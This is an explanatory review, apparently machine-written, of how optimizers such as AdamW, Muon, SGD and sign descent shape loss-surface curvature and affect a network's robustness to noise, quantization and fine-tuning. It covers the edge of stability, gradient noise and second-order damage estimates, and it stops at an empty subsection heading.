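# How the choice of optimizer affects a neural network's robustness to later weight changes

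## Optimizers, loss surfaces and changes to trained weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which training sets through many small corrections. The optimizer is the rule that turns each measurement of error into a correction. After training, engineers often round the weights to save memory or train them further on a narrower task. Networks that perform equally well before such a change can perform quite differently after it, and researchers suspect that the optimizer is one cause. A popular explanation is that some optimizers reach "flatter" solutions than others, where the error grows slowly as the weights change.

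Training reduces the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its data. For a language model, this is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over the text. The loss $L(\theta)$ depends on $\theta$, the full list of weights. Treating $L(\theta)$ as the height at each possible $\theta$ gives a loss surface, and training moves downhill on it. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the slope of the surface for each weight. It describes the surface only near the current weights, so a method that relies on it works without information about the surface as a whole.

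If a loss function is strictly convex and has a minimum, every sound optimizer converges to that minimum, and optimizers differ only in how long they take. A function is strictly convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph everywhere in between, and such a function has at most one minimum. The simplest example is $f(w) = \frac{a}{2}(w-c)^2$ with $a > 0$, whose minimum is at $c$. However, an optimizer's settings can change where it converges. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) proves that on this function, gradient descent with constant weight decay $\lambda$, a term that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, converges to $ac/(a+\lambda)$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, that is about 9% short of $c$.

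A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and should return the input unchanged, has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. This loss is zero everywhere on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, including at $(1, 1)$, $(2, \frac{1}{2})$ and $(-1, -1)$. Real networks have far more of this freedom. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged, and a large network often has more weights than its data can determine. Many sets of weights therefore have nearly the same loss, and which one training reaches depends on the starting point, the order of the data and the optimizer. An optimizer's tendency to reach one kind of solution among many that fit equally well is its implicit bias.

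### The update rules

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the plainest optimizer:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $t$ counts the steps, $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of training examples, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales the step. The learning rate is the same for every weight, so each weight moves in proportion to its gradient. Most users add momentum by keeping a running sum $m_t = \mu m_{t-1} + g_t$, with $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and using $m_t$ in place of $g_t$ in the update.

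Adam gives each weight a step size of its own. It keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square,

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}),$$

where $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old gradients fade (Apte uses 0.9 and 0.95). Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. Dividing $m_t$ by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $v_t$ by $1-\beta_2^t$ repairs this and gives the corrected averages, written $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. AdamW, the usual version for language models, then takes the step

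$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t.$$

The square, the root and the division act on each weight separately. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the last term is weight decay with strength $\lambda$. On the first step, $\hat m_t$ equals the gradient and $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ equals its absolute value, so apart from weight decay, every weight with a non-negligible gradient moves by almost exactly $\eta$, regardless of the gradient's size. Later, a weight whose gradients have a consistent sign keeps moving at about that rate, while one whose gradients keep changing sign moves much less.

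Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, and Muon, which dates from 2024, treats each matrix as one object. Let $W_t$ be such a matrix, $G_t$ its gradient and $M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t$ its momentum. The singular value decomposition writes $M_t = U \Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $V$ and $U$ are perpendicular input and output directions and $\Sigma$ holds a strength for each pair, the singular values. Muon discards the strengths:

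$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, U V^\top$$

If the momentum has singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, the update has 1, 1 and 1, so a direction that barely appears in the gradients gets as large a step as the dominant one. An exact decomposition at every step would take too much computation. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes the reference implementation, which approximates $UV^\top$ with five rounds of matrix multiplication, called a Newton–Schulz iteration. Muon is not a second-order method, because it does not estimate the curvature of the loss (Xu, 2026, *Survey of Optimizers*), though the name "Newton–Schulz" misleads some readers into thinking it is.

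Comparisons also include three other families of optimizers. Shampoo keeps running statistics of the rows and columns of each gradient matrix and multiplies the gradient on both sides by inverse roots of these statistics, which reduces the dominance of directions where gradients have long been large. Sign-based optimizers such as Lion keep only the sign of each entry of an averaged gradient, so all weights move by the same amount. Gradient-free optimizers use the loss at several slightly altered sets of weights to choose each update.

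AdamW was long the default optimizer for language models, and Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues still call it the de facto choice for most of them in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026). But Apte reports that Muon is now the main optimizer for the open frontier mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token) released since 2025 with disclosed recipes. His examples are GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which have between 355 billion and 1.6 trillion weights.

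Models described as "trained with Muon" nearly always use a mixture of optimizers, because Muon orthogonalizes updates and orthogonalizing a vector makes no sense. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek updates most modules with Muon but keeps AdamW for the embeddings, the prediction head and the normalization weights. For DeepSeek's next model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a third update rule for the embedding tables and prediction head, and a Muon variant that splits some attention matrices by attention head before the update.

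Most existing models differ from the newest releases. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) note in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that most open models were pretrained with Adam, so anyone who adapts a downloaded model will probably be changing weights that Adam produced. Adam is also the default for further training in Megatron-Core and ms-swift, two widely used software packages, according to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026). Xu finds no alternative that consistently outperforms AdamW, since rankings change with model size, batch size, data budget and tuning effort. Any comparison of AdamW with Muon therefore depends on the particular settings used for each.

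### Curvature, sharpness and basins

Two minima with the same loss can differ in how much the loss rises when the weights change. For example, the one-weight loss $f(w) = \frac{1}{2} h w^2$ has its minimum of zero at $w = 0$ whether $h$ is 1 or 100. Changing $w$ from 0 to 0.1 raises the loss to 0.005 if $h = 1$ and to 0.5 if $h = 100$. The number $h$ is the second derivative of the loss, or its curvature. A minimum with low curvature is called flat, and one with high curvature is called sharp.

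With many weights the curvature depends on the direction of travel. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of all second derivatives, with entries $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial\theta_i \partial\theta_j$. For a small change $\delta$ to the weights,

$$L(\theta + \delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

and near a minimum the gradient term almost vanishes, which leaves the Hessian term. For a direction $u$ of length one, the number $u^\top H u$ is the directional curvature along $u$. Its highest possible value is the largest eigenvalue of $H$, the curvature in the single steepest direction. The trace of $H$, the sum of its diagonal entries and also of its eigenvalues, equals the average directional curvature multiplied by the number of weights. A solution can have a large top eigenvalue and a modest trace if it is steep in a handful of directions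 and level in the rest.

The toy network shows how much the direction of a weight change matters. At $(1, 1)$ all four entries of its Hessian equal 1, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 and the trace is 2. Raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss from zero to about 0.022. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.1 moves the weights the same distance but increases the loss to only 0.00005, about four hundred times less. This small rise comes from higher-order terms, which the Hessian doesn't include.

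Even a network with 30 million weights has a Hessian with about $9 \times 10^{14}$ entries, which is too many to write out. Researchers instead estimate its trace or top eigenvalue, or move the weights a set distance and record the rise in loss. All of these measures are called "sharpness", but they can rank two networks differently.

Researchers first became interested in flat minima to explain why some networks do better than others on new data. The old argument was that noise in SGD keeps training out of narrow minima and that wide ones generalize better. This led to methods that seek flat minima directly, such as sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Generalization and robustness to weight changes are separate properties, so evidence that flatness improves one is not evidence that it improves the other.

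"Basin" has several meanings. In optimization theory, a basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which descent leads to the same minimum. Papers on trained networks often mean the region of low loss around one solution, regardless of how training reached it. Others mean a set of solutions joined by low-loss paths. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) describes linearly connected basins, in which a weighted average of two solutions is roughly a solution too. Work on language models also uses the word for a zone in which benchmark scores stay put. That zone can extend well past the region of low loss, because a multiple-choice answer changes only when a wrong option overtakes the right one. Apte writes of a basin of good learning rates, which is not a region of weight space. The most useful core meaning is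 a connected region of weight space in which the loss stays low, and any claim about such a region depends on how researchers tested the connection or measured the width.

### Ways of changing trained weights

The cleanest test is random noise. Li and colleagues took models with 30 to 600 million weights, added Gaussian noise to each weight matrix, scaled to a fixed fraction of the matrix's norm (2 per cent in their main comparison), and measured how much the loss rose. At every data budget they tested, the loss rose less in models pretrained with AdamW than in those pretrained with Muon, and the difference grew with the amount of training data. But the Muon models started from a lower loss, and at small budgets they could still have the lower loss after the noise. Because an optimizer can affect both the starting loss and the rise, it is useful to compare models that had the same loss before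 the change.

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. Four bits allow 16 possible values, usually multiplied by a scale shared by a block of weights, and rounding moves a weight by at most half the gap between neighbouring values. Post-training quantization does this without retraining the model afterwards. The weights determine the rounding error, although it looks a little like noise. A few very large weights in a block widen the gaps between values, so all the other weights in the block are rounded more coarsely. Two models can therefore receive changes of different sizes even if the loss surface is equally flat around both.

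Most language models become usable products through fine-tuning, which is further training after pretraining. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text (45 trillion tokens of text and images for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). Developers then train it on a much smaller set of example answers or reward it for good outputs. This moves the weights in directions that improve performance on the new task, and there is no reason to expect these to be typical random directions. The usual drawback is forgetting, which is a rise in the pretraining loss or a drop in earlier abilities.

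Models fine-tuned at a high learning rate tend to learn more of the new task and forget more of the old one, so a single run shows little about how well a pretrained model can learn a new task without forgetting. Li and colleagues fine-tune each model many times with different settings and plot the loss on the new task against the loss on pretraining data. The best combinations of the two losses form a curve called the learning-forgetting tradeoff.

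Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it,

$$W = W_0 + \tilde\alpha B A,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\tilde\alpha$ is a fixed scale. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at the outset. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and $r = 8$, a setting that Qu and colleagues use, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers in place of 16.8 million, and the change it makes can involve at most eight directions of the matrix.

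### Two claims about the optimizer

Most research on optimizers measures how fast they lower the loss. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2026) compares carefully tuned optimizers and finds that matrix methods such as Muon are 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. If the speed-up stays at ten per cent for larger models, a difference in how well the trained model keeps its performance after later weight changes could easily matter more.

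Pascanu and colleagues argue that the field should judge optimizers by the solutions they reach as well as by their speed. They say that large networks reliably find good solutions, despite early fears of bad local minima, and that this encouraged researchers to treat training as a nearly convex problem where only speed matters. But training seems to have a short early phase in which it jumps between basins, then a long one inside a single, locally convex region. Different optimizers take different paths through the early phase and can end in minima with different properties. They conclude that the optimizer, like the architecture, restricts which functions a network can learn in practice, and that researchers could design optimizers to produce, for example, sparse weights or resistance to forgetting.

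The position paper addresses two objections. The first is that a special optimizer is unnecessary because a designer can often get the same effect by reparameterizing the model. The paper accepts this equivalence but argues that changing the optimizer is sometimes easier, especially for a pretrained model whose architecture is already fixed. The second objection is that preferences should come from data instead of being built in by hand. The paper replies that every training procedure has some bias, so it is better to know which. It supports its case with examples it likens to thought experiments, the main one using small networks and handwritten digits. These examples give reason to study the question in language models but don't answer it there.

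To test whether the optimizer affects how much a network's performance drops when its weights change, researchers can train networks with different optimizers to the same loss, apply the same kind of weight change to each and compare the damage. To show that the optimizer has this effect because it finds flatter minima, they must also measure the curvature, preferably along the directions in which the weights actually move, and show that it accounts for the difference in damage. Altering the flatness while keeping the optimizer fixed would provide stronger evidence.

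The optimizer could affect robustness even if flatness does not. For example, it might produce weights of a different size, or a few extreme values that quantize badly. Li and colleagues offer an explanation of their fine-tuning results that doesn't involve curvature. They measure the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong token's score, relative to the spread of the wrong scores. Models pretrained with Muon have the higher ratio at small data budgets, and those pretrained with AdamW have the higher ratio at large ones. The better tradeoff between learning and forgetting also shifts from Muon to AdamW as the budget grows. The ratio fits the noise test less well, because the AdamW models already lose less in that test at small budgets.

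## Theory of why different optimizers reach different solutions

Theorists have traced implicit bias, an optimizer's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others, to how step length is measured, how large the steps are, and how noisy the gradients are. Most of the proofs cover linear models or quadratic losses, so only experiments can show whether the same bias occurs in a large network.

### Steepest descent under different norms

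The direction of steepest descent depends on how one measures distance. A norm is a rule that assigns a size to a vector or matrix. For a gradient matrix $G$ and a norm $\|\cdot\|$, the steepest step of size one is the matrix $D$ in

$$D = \arg\max_{\|D'\| \le 1} \langle G, D' \rangle, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta D,$$

where $\langle G, D' \rangle$ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. To a first approximation, subtracting $D$ lowers the loss more than any other step of the same size.

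Under the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, $D$ is the gradient divided by its length, so the method is gradient descent with steps of fixed length. If the norm is instead the largest absolute value of any entry, each entry of $D$ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 regardless of the others. The best choice for each is the sign of the matching gradient entry, which gives sign descent. Under the spectral norm, the largest singular value, the best step is $UV^\top$, the update of Muon without momentum. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these methods as one family.

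After its first step, Adam matches sign descent only approximately. Adam's running averages make it hard to analyse, so theorists often study sign descent instead.

Qu and colleagues proved where sign descent and Muon end up on a small problem. The model is a single matrix $W$, and the data are one input $x$ with one target $y$. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}\|Wx - y\|_2^2$, and infinitely many matrices bring it to zero if $x$ has two or more entries. Training starts from $W = 0$. The step sizes shrink towards zero, so that the steps can settle, but their sum is infinite, so that training can't stop short. The two methods then converge to

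$$W_{\text{sign}} = \frac{y\,\mathrm{sign}(x)^\top}{\|x\|_1}, \qquad W_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\|x\|_2^2},$$

where $\|x\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $x$ and $\|x\|_2$ is its Euclidean length. Among all matrices that fit the example, $W_{\text{sign}}$ has the smallest possible largest entry and $W_{\text{Muon}}$ has the smallest possible spectral norm.

The proof uses the form of the gradient, $(Wx - y)x^\top$. Its signs are the signs of $Wx - y$ multiplied by the signs of $x$, so sign descent only adds multiples of $\mathrm{sign}(x)^\top$ to the rows of $W$. Muon only adds multiples of $x^\top$ to the rows. In each case, exactly one matrix with rows of that form fits the example.

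When $x = (2, 1)$ and $y = 3$, any pair of weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 3$ fits. Sign descent reaches $3 \times (1, 1)/3 = (1, 1)$, and Muon reaches $3 \times (2, 1)/5 = (1.2, 0.6)$. Both fit exactly, since $2 + 1 = 3$ and $2.4 + 0.6 = 3$. Each method's solution is the smaller of the two by that method's own measure. For sign descent, the measure is the largest entry, which is 1 compared with 1.2 for Muon. For Muon, it is the spectral norm, which for a single row is the Euclidean length, and this is $\sqrt{1.8} \approx 1.34$ compared with $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ for sign descent.

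The solutions $(1, 1)$ and $(1.2, 0.6)$ are equally flat, with the same curvature in every direction, because the Hessian of this loss has entries 4, 2, 2 and 1 at every point. But if random noise is proportional to the length of the weight vector, as in the test by Li and colleagues, the expected rise in loss is 11% larger at $(1, 1)$. If a quantizer sets its grid by the largest weight, the largest possible rounding error is 20% larger at $(1.2, 0.6)$. In this model, then, an optimizer can change robustness without changing flatness, and which solution is more robust depends on the kind of weight change.

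The theorems leave out momentum and Adam's averages, although Qu and colleagues ran the full versions of both optimizers on a toy regression and saw them approach the predicted solutions. Plain gradient descent from zero also reaches $(1.2, 0.6)$, because its updates are multiples of $x$ too, so the result distinguishes Muon from sign descent but not from SGD. From a nonzero start, the same argument applies to the change in $W$, so the optimizer favours a small change in $W$ rather than small weights. Real networks start from random weights and have many layers, and nobody has proved a comparable theorem for them.

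### Weights and activations in trained language models

If these biases carry over to language models, they should be measurable in the weights. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2 small once with AdamW and once with Muon. They computed the stable rank of each linear layer, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1 has a stable rank of 1.01, and one with three equal singular values has a stable rank of 3. The average stable rank was 65.75 under AdamW and 114.72 under Muon. Qu and colleagues also found a higher stable rank under Muon in the attention matrices of models with 561 million weights.

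The likely reason is that every Muon update has nearly equal singular values, so the sum of many updates also spreads over many directions. The theorems for linear regression don't predict this difference, because both of their solutions have rank one and therefore a stable rank of exactly 1. The theory is connected to the measurement only loosely, in that a smaller largest singular value means a higher stable rank if the sum of squared singular values is fixed. The GPT-2 models also differed slightly in quality, with a validation loss of 3.010 for AdamW and 2.974 for Muon, but this gap seems too small to explain such different spectra.

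The two optimizers also produced different activations, which are the numbers that pass between layers as the network processes text. Liu and colleagues measured sparsity, meaning how far a few large entries dominate an activation vector. Activations were sparser under AdamW, especially at the inputs to linear layers. They explain this with the inequality

$$\|Wx\|_\beta \le \|W\|_{\alpha,\beta}\,\|x\|_\alpha,$$

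in which $\|W\|_{\alpha,\beta}$ is the most that $W$ can enlarge a vector when one measures inputs by the norm $\alpha$ and outputs by the norm $\beta$. The largest entry of $W$ is the case $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = \infty$. The spectral norm is the case $\alpha = \beta = 2$. Liu and colleagues suggest that an optimizer that limits its updates in one of these norms also acts as a penalty on the matching norm of the activations. A penalty on the 1-norm is a standard way to get sparse solutions in statistics.

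Liu and colleagues tested the idea on five optimizers, two of which came from norms that neither Adam nor Muon uses. Inputs were sparser whenever $\alpha$ was 1, and outputs were sparser whenever $\beta$ was 1. This is better evidence than a comparison of AdamW with Muon alone, because the norm predicted the result for methods that differ in other ways. But the inequality only limits how large an output can be. It doesn't prove that training shrinks the activations, and their later theorem on fine-tuning has to assume this effect. The runs also lasted only 4,000 steps.

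An optimizer's bias could affect curvature through the network's activations. In the toy regression, the Hessian depends only on the input $x$, which the data fix. In a deep network, the input to a layer is the output of the layers before it, which the optimizer has shaped. If the inputs are sparse, the curvature concentrates on the weights that multiply the few large entries. Sparsity therefore affects which weight changes do the most damage, but it need not change the total curvature. In the toy regression, for example, the trace of the Hessian depends on the Euclidean length of $x$, not on how sparse it is.

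### Step size and the edge of stability

The learning rate limits how sharp a solution gradient descent can settle in. On the one-weight loss $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$ the gradient is $hw$, so each step gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta h w_t = (1 - \eta h)\,w_t.$$

The weight approaches zero only if $|1 - \eta h| < 1$, which for positive $h$ means $h < 2/\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. At $h = 19$, the factor $1 - \eta h$ is −0.9, so the weight changes sign at each step but gets closer to zero. At $h = 21$, the factor is −1.1, so each jump is larger than the last.

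A quadratic loss with many weights splits into a separate one-dimensional problem along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so whether gradient descent converges depends on the largest eigenvalue. Gradient descent converges from every starting point if that eigenvalue is below $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the eigenvalue is above $2/\eta$, training diverges from almost every starting point. The exceptions are points whose displacement from the minimum has no component along any eigenvector with an eigenvalue above $2/\eta$.

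In a neural network, the curvature of the loss changes as the weights move. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained three architectures at a range of step sizes $\eta$, using the gradient on all the training data at each step. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose to about $2/\eta$, then hovered at or just above that value. In this regime, which they called the edge of stability, the loss no longer fell at every step but kept falling over longer periods.

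On a quadratic loss, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ diverges once the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. Islamov and colleagues recount the explanation Damian, Nichani and Lee gave in 2023 for why neural network training doesn't. If the weights oscillate by a distance $a$ on either side of a valley floor with curvature $h$, the oscillation adds about $\frac{1}{2}a^2h$ to the loss. Since $h$ varies along the valley, gradient descent can reduce this extra loss by moving to where $h$ is smaller. Once $h$ falls below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies down and the curvature can start to rise again.

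A larger learning rate forces gradient descent towards solutions with a smaller top Hessian eigenvalue. This limits curvature only in the sharpest direction, so it doesn't determine the Hessian's trace, which is the sum of all its eigenvalues.

Adam has a limit of its own. It multiplies the averaged gradient of each weight by a factor $p = 1/(\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon)$. If $p$ changes slowly, the calculation above still works with $ph$ in place of $h$. A weight with a history of large gradients has a small $p$ and can tolerate high curvature. For the whole network, the relevant number is the largest eigenvalue of $PH$, where the matrix $P$, called the preconditioner, holds these factors. Momentum raises the threshold. With the momentum rule $m_t = \mu m_{t-1} + g_t$, the one-weight problem becomes

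$$w_{t+1} = (1 + \mu - \eta h)\,w_t - \mu\,w_{t-1},$$

which diverges once $h$ exceeds $(2 + 2\mu)/\eta$. Earlier experiments found that Adam and similar methods hover near such an adaptive threshold.

Muon can exceed this threshold. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) rewrote Muon's update with a preconditioner and tracked the largest eigenvalue of $PH$ during training. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 200 units on 200 images from each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, using all of these images at each step. With $\mu = 0.9$, the threshold is $3.8/\eta$. The eigenvalue rose above it at both learning rates they show, and training remained stable.

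Čović and colleagues suspect the cause is the shape of Muon's preconditioner. Adam's is diagonal and treats each weight separately, while Muon's mixes the weights within a matrix. They suggest that Muon's steps therefore align poorly with the steep directions of $PH$. But a simpler cause may be enough. For a single weight, Muon without momentum is sign descent, which always moves by exactly $\eta$. It can't diverge on $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, however large $h$ is, because it ends up bouncing within $\eta$ of the minimum. Its preconditioner is one divided by the size of the gradient, or $1/(h|w|)$, so the preconditioned curvature is $1/|w|$, which passes any threshold as $w$ nears zero, whatever $h$ is. Islamov and colleagues found that the adaptive threshold also fails for sign descent in a real network. Sign descent has a diagonal preconditioner, so the mixing of weights can't be the whole explanation.

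Islamov and colleagues also found a measure by which such methods do sit at an edge. They define generalized sharpness as the highest curvature over all steps of size one, with size measured in the optimizer's own norm:

$$S = \max_{\|d\| = 1} d^\top H d.$$

Under the Euclidean norm, $S$ is the largest eigenvalue. The experiments used small image networks and a small transformer, again trained on all the data at each step. For spectral descent, which takes Muon's direction but scales the step by the size of the gradient, $S$ rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there or slightly above. On CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue stayed far below $2/\eta$. When the steps had a fixed length, as in Muon, the same pattern held once $S$ was divided by the size of the gradient.

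Muon can be beyond the edge by one measure and at the edge by another. A limit on $S$ only loosely limits the largest ordinary eigenvalue. For a single $n$ by $n$ matrix, a step with spectral norm 1 can have a Euclidean length anywhere from 1 to $\sqrt{n}$, so if $S$ equals $2/\eta$, the largest eigenvalue can lie anywhere from $2/(n\eta)$ to $2/\eta$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, the upper bound is 4,096 times the lower one. Knowing that two optimizers each train at their own edge therefore doesn't tell us which has found the flatter solution.

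Even in the optimizer's own norm, step sizes beyond the edge may not always cause divergence. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, proved that a step size above $2/S$ guarantees divergence from almost every starting point only if the norm comes from an inner product, as the Euclidean norm does. For every other norm in the smooth class they study, there is a quadratic loss on which gradient descent still converges from a whole region of starting points. In one example with two weights, $2/S$ is 4/3, but gradient descent still converges from about a third of starting directions at step sizes between 4/3 and 2. The theorem can't explain Muon's stability, because the spectral norm isn't smooth enough for it to apply. When Zaika and Shumaylov extend part of their analysis to the spectral norm, the extra stable regions they found around attracting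 directions disappear.

Results for language models are similar but more complicated. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 22 million to 1 billion weights, trained using Muon without momentum. Generalized sharpness, again divided by the size of the gradient, levelled off near $2/\eta$ in the runs where it was measured. In the one-weight quadratic problem, $\eta h = 2$ is also the point at which a step leaves the loss unchanged and the next step exactly reverses it. Under Muon, however, the average change in loss approached zero before generalized sharpness reached its threshold, and successive updates stayed far from exact reversal. So step size does constrain Muon at this scale, but intuition from gradient descent is a poor guide to how.

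The ranking of optimizers by flatness depends on the learning-rate schedule. In a separate experiment, Čović and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with tuned versions of Muon, SGD and Adam. They measured adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight change to the size of the weights. With a fixed learning rate, Muon was the flattest at 0.82, against 1.93 for Adam and 2.06 for SGD. With a learning rate that fell linearly, Muon was the sharpest at 0.71, against 0.56 for Adam and 0.32 for SGD. A falling learning rate raises the limit $2/\eta$, yet all three optimizers ended flatter with it. The limit evidently doesn't determine where training ends up, although the tuned settings also differed between schedules.

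### Noise in the gradient

The oldest explanation for flat solutions is that noise in SGD keeps training out of sharp minima. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed in 1997 that flat minima generalize better, and Keskar and colleagues linked large batches to sharp minima in 2017. A large batch averages out the noise, so training can settle in the first minimum it reaches, even if it is sharp.

The one-weight problem shows what this argument needs. Suppose that the gradient from a batch of $b$ examples is $hw$ plus a random error with variance $\sigma^2/b$. The weight never comes to rest. Once its fluctuations have settled, its expected loss above the minimum is

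$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{2b\,(2 - \eta h)},$$

or about $\eta\sigma^2/4b$ when $\eta h$ is small. Doubling the learning rate then has the same effect as halving the batch size, and for this reason researchers often combine the two into an effective noise scale $\eta/b$, which also comes up in work on merging networks. But $h$ hardly affects the result until it nears the stability limit. If the noise were equally strong everywhere, it would lift the weights about equally far up the walls of narrow and wide valleys.

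The preference for flat valleys becomes much stronger if the noise is larger where the curvature is higher. Huang and Deng (2026) report in their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, that this is generally the case for SGD, whose noise is strongest along steep directions. They add that SGD usually settles at a lower sharpness than full-batch gradient descent with the same learning rate $\eta$, whose sharpness tends to climb to $2/\eta$. But the preference can reverse if the training labels contain errors that are larger in some directions than in others.

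Measurements on small networks support the direction of the effect. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, compared small-batch with large-batch SGD on standard image benchmarks, using several random seeds. The largest Hessian eigenvalue was 11.8 times as large for the large-batch network as for the small-batch network, meaning the small-batch solution was flatter. Test accuracy differed by 1.61 percentage points. Johannsen also added noise of seven different sizes to the weights, which confirmed the difference in curvature. This noise test is the most relevant to robustness, but it included no language models and no optimizer other than SGD.

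The size of the effect is harder to predict. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) derives a law in which sharpness is proportional to $b/\eta$, the ratio of batch size to learning rate, and tests it with SGD at a fixed learning rate of 0.01 and three random seeds. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised sharpness from about 388 to 71,656, a factor of 185, whereas the law predicts a factor of 16. The paper attributes the mismatch to an approximation in the sharpness measure and to limited training time. Training time is a serious confound because, with the same number of passes through the data, a batch size of 512 allows only a sixteenth as many updates as a batch size of 32. The results on CIFAR-10 were less clear, partly because the network trained with batches of 32 had not converged. Neither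 experiment compares networks at the same loss.

For Adam, even the direction of the effect depends on the settings. Cattaneo and Shigida (2026), in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam*, begin with SGD with momentum. They replace it with an approximate version that has no memory of past gradients, then average over the possible orders of the data. To this approximation, the optimizer follows the gradient of

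$$L + \frac{\eta\mu}{2(1-\mu)^2}\,\|\nabla L\|^2 + \frac{\eta\mu}{2(1-\mu)(1+\mu)}\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{b}$$

instead of the gradient of $L$ alone. The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the gradients of single examples vary, and its trace is their total variance. Both added terms steer training away from places where the gradient is large or noisy, which tend to be sharp. With $\mu = 0.9$, their coefficients are $45\eta$ and about $2.4\eta/b$.

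The same calculation for Adam contains a term that pushes towards sharper regions. With large batches, a higher $\beta_2$, which makes Adam average squared gradients over more steps, strengthens that push. With small batches, gradient noise reverses this effect, so a higher $\beta_2$ can offset the push. The theory predicts that the reversal happens near the batch size at which the noise in the gradient is about as large as the gradient itself. Experiments with small language models, and a larger run with a single pass through the data, agreed with the predicted directions. Changing the batch size can therefore change which of two AdamW runs that differ only in $\beta_2$ reaches the sharper solution.

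## How curvature predicts the damage from a weight change

When something moves trained weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$, the damage is the rise in the original training loss, $L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta)$. Consider the loss along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, with $s$ running from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Calculus gives an exact formula for the rise:

$$L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta) = \nabla L(\theta)^\top \delta + \int_0^1 (1-s)\; \delta^\top H(\theta + s\delta)\,\delta \; ds.$$

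The first term is how much the loss would rise if the initial slope stayed constant. The integral adds the effect of curvature along the line. Curvature near the start counts most because it changes the slope over the rest of the line. If the Hessian hardly changes along the line, $\delta^\top H \delta$ comes out of the integral, and $1-s$ integrates to one half. This gives the gradient term plus $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$, which is the second-order expansion.

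Most researchers then drop the gradient term. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, reason that pretraining lasts so many steps that the gradient is small by the end, and Liu and colleagues similarly assume that pretraining ends near a local minimum. For random noise there is a better reason. A move $\delta$ is exactly as likely as the opposite move $-\delta$, so the gradient term averages to zero however large the gradient is. Without that term,

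$$\text{damage} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2\,\kappa(\delta), \qquad \kappa(\delta) = \frac{\delta^\top H \delta}{\|\delta\|^2}.$$

The damage is half the directional curvature $\kappa$ times the squared distance moved, so moving twice as far in the same direction does four times the damage.

### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning moves

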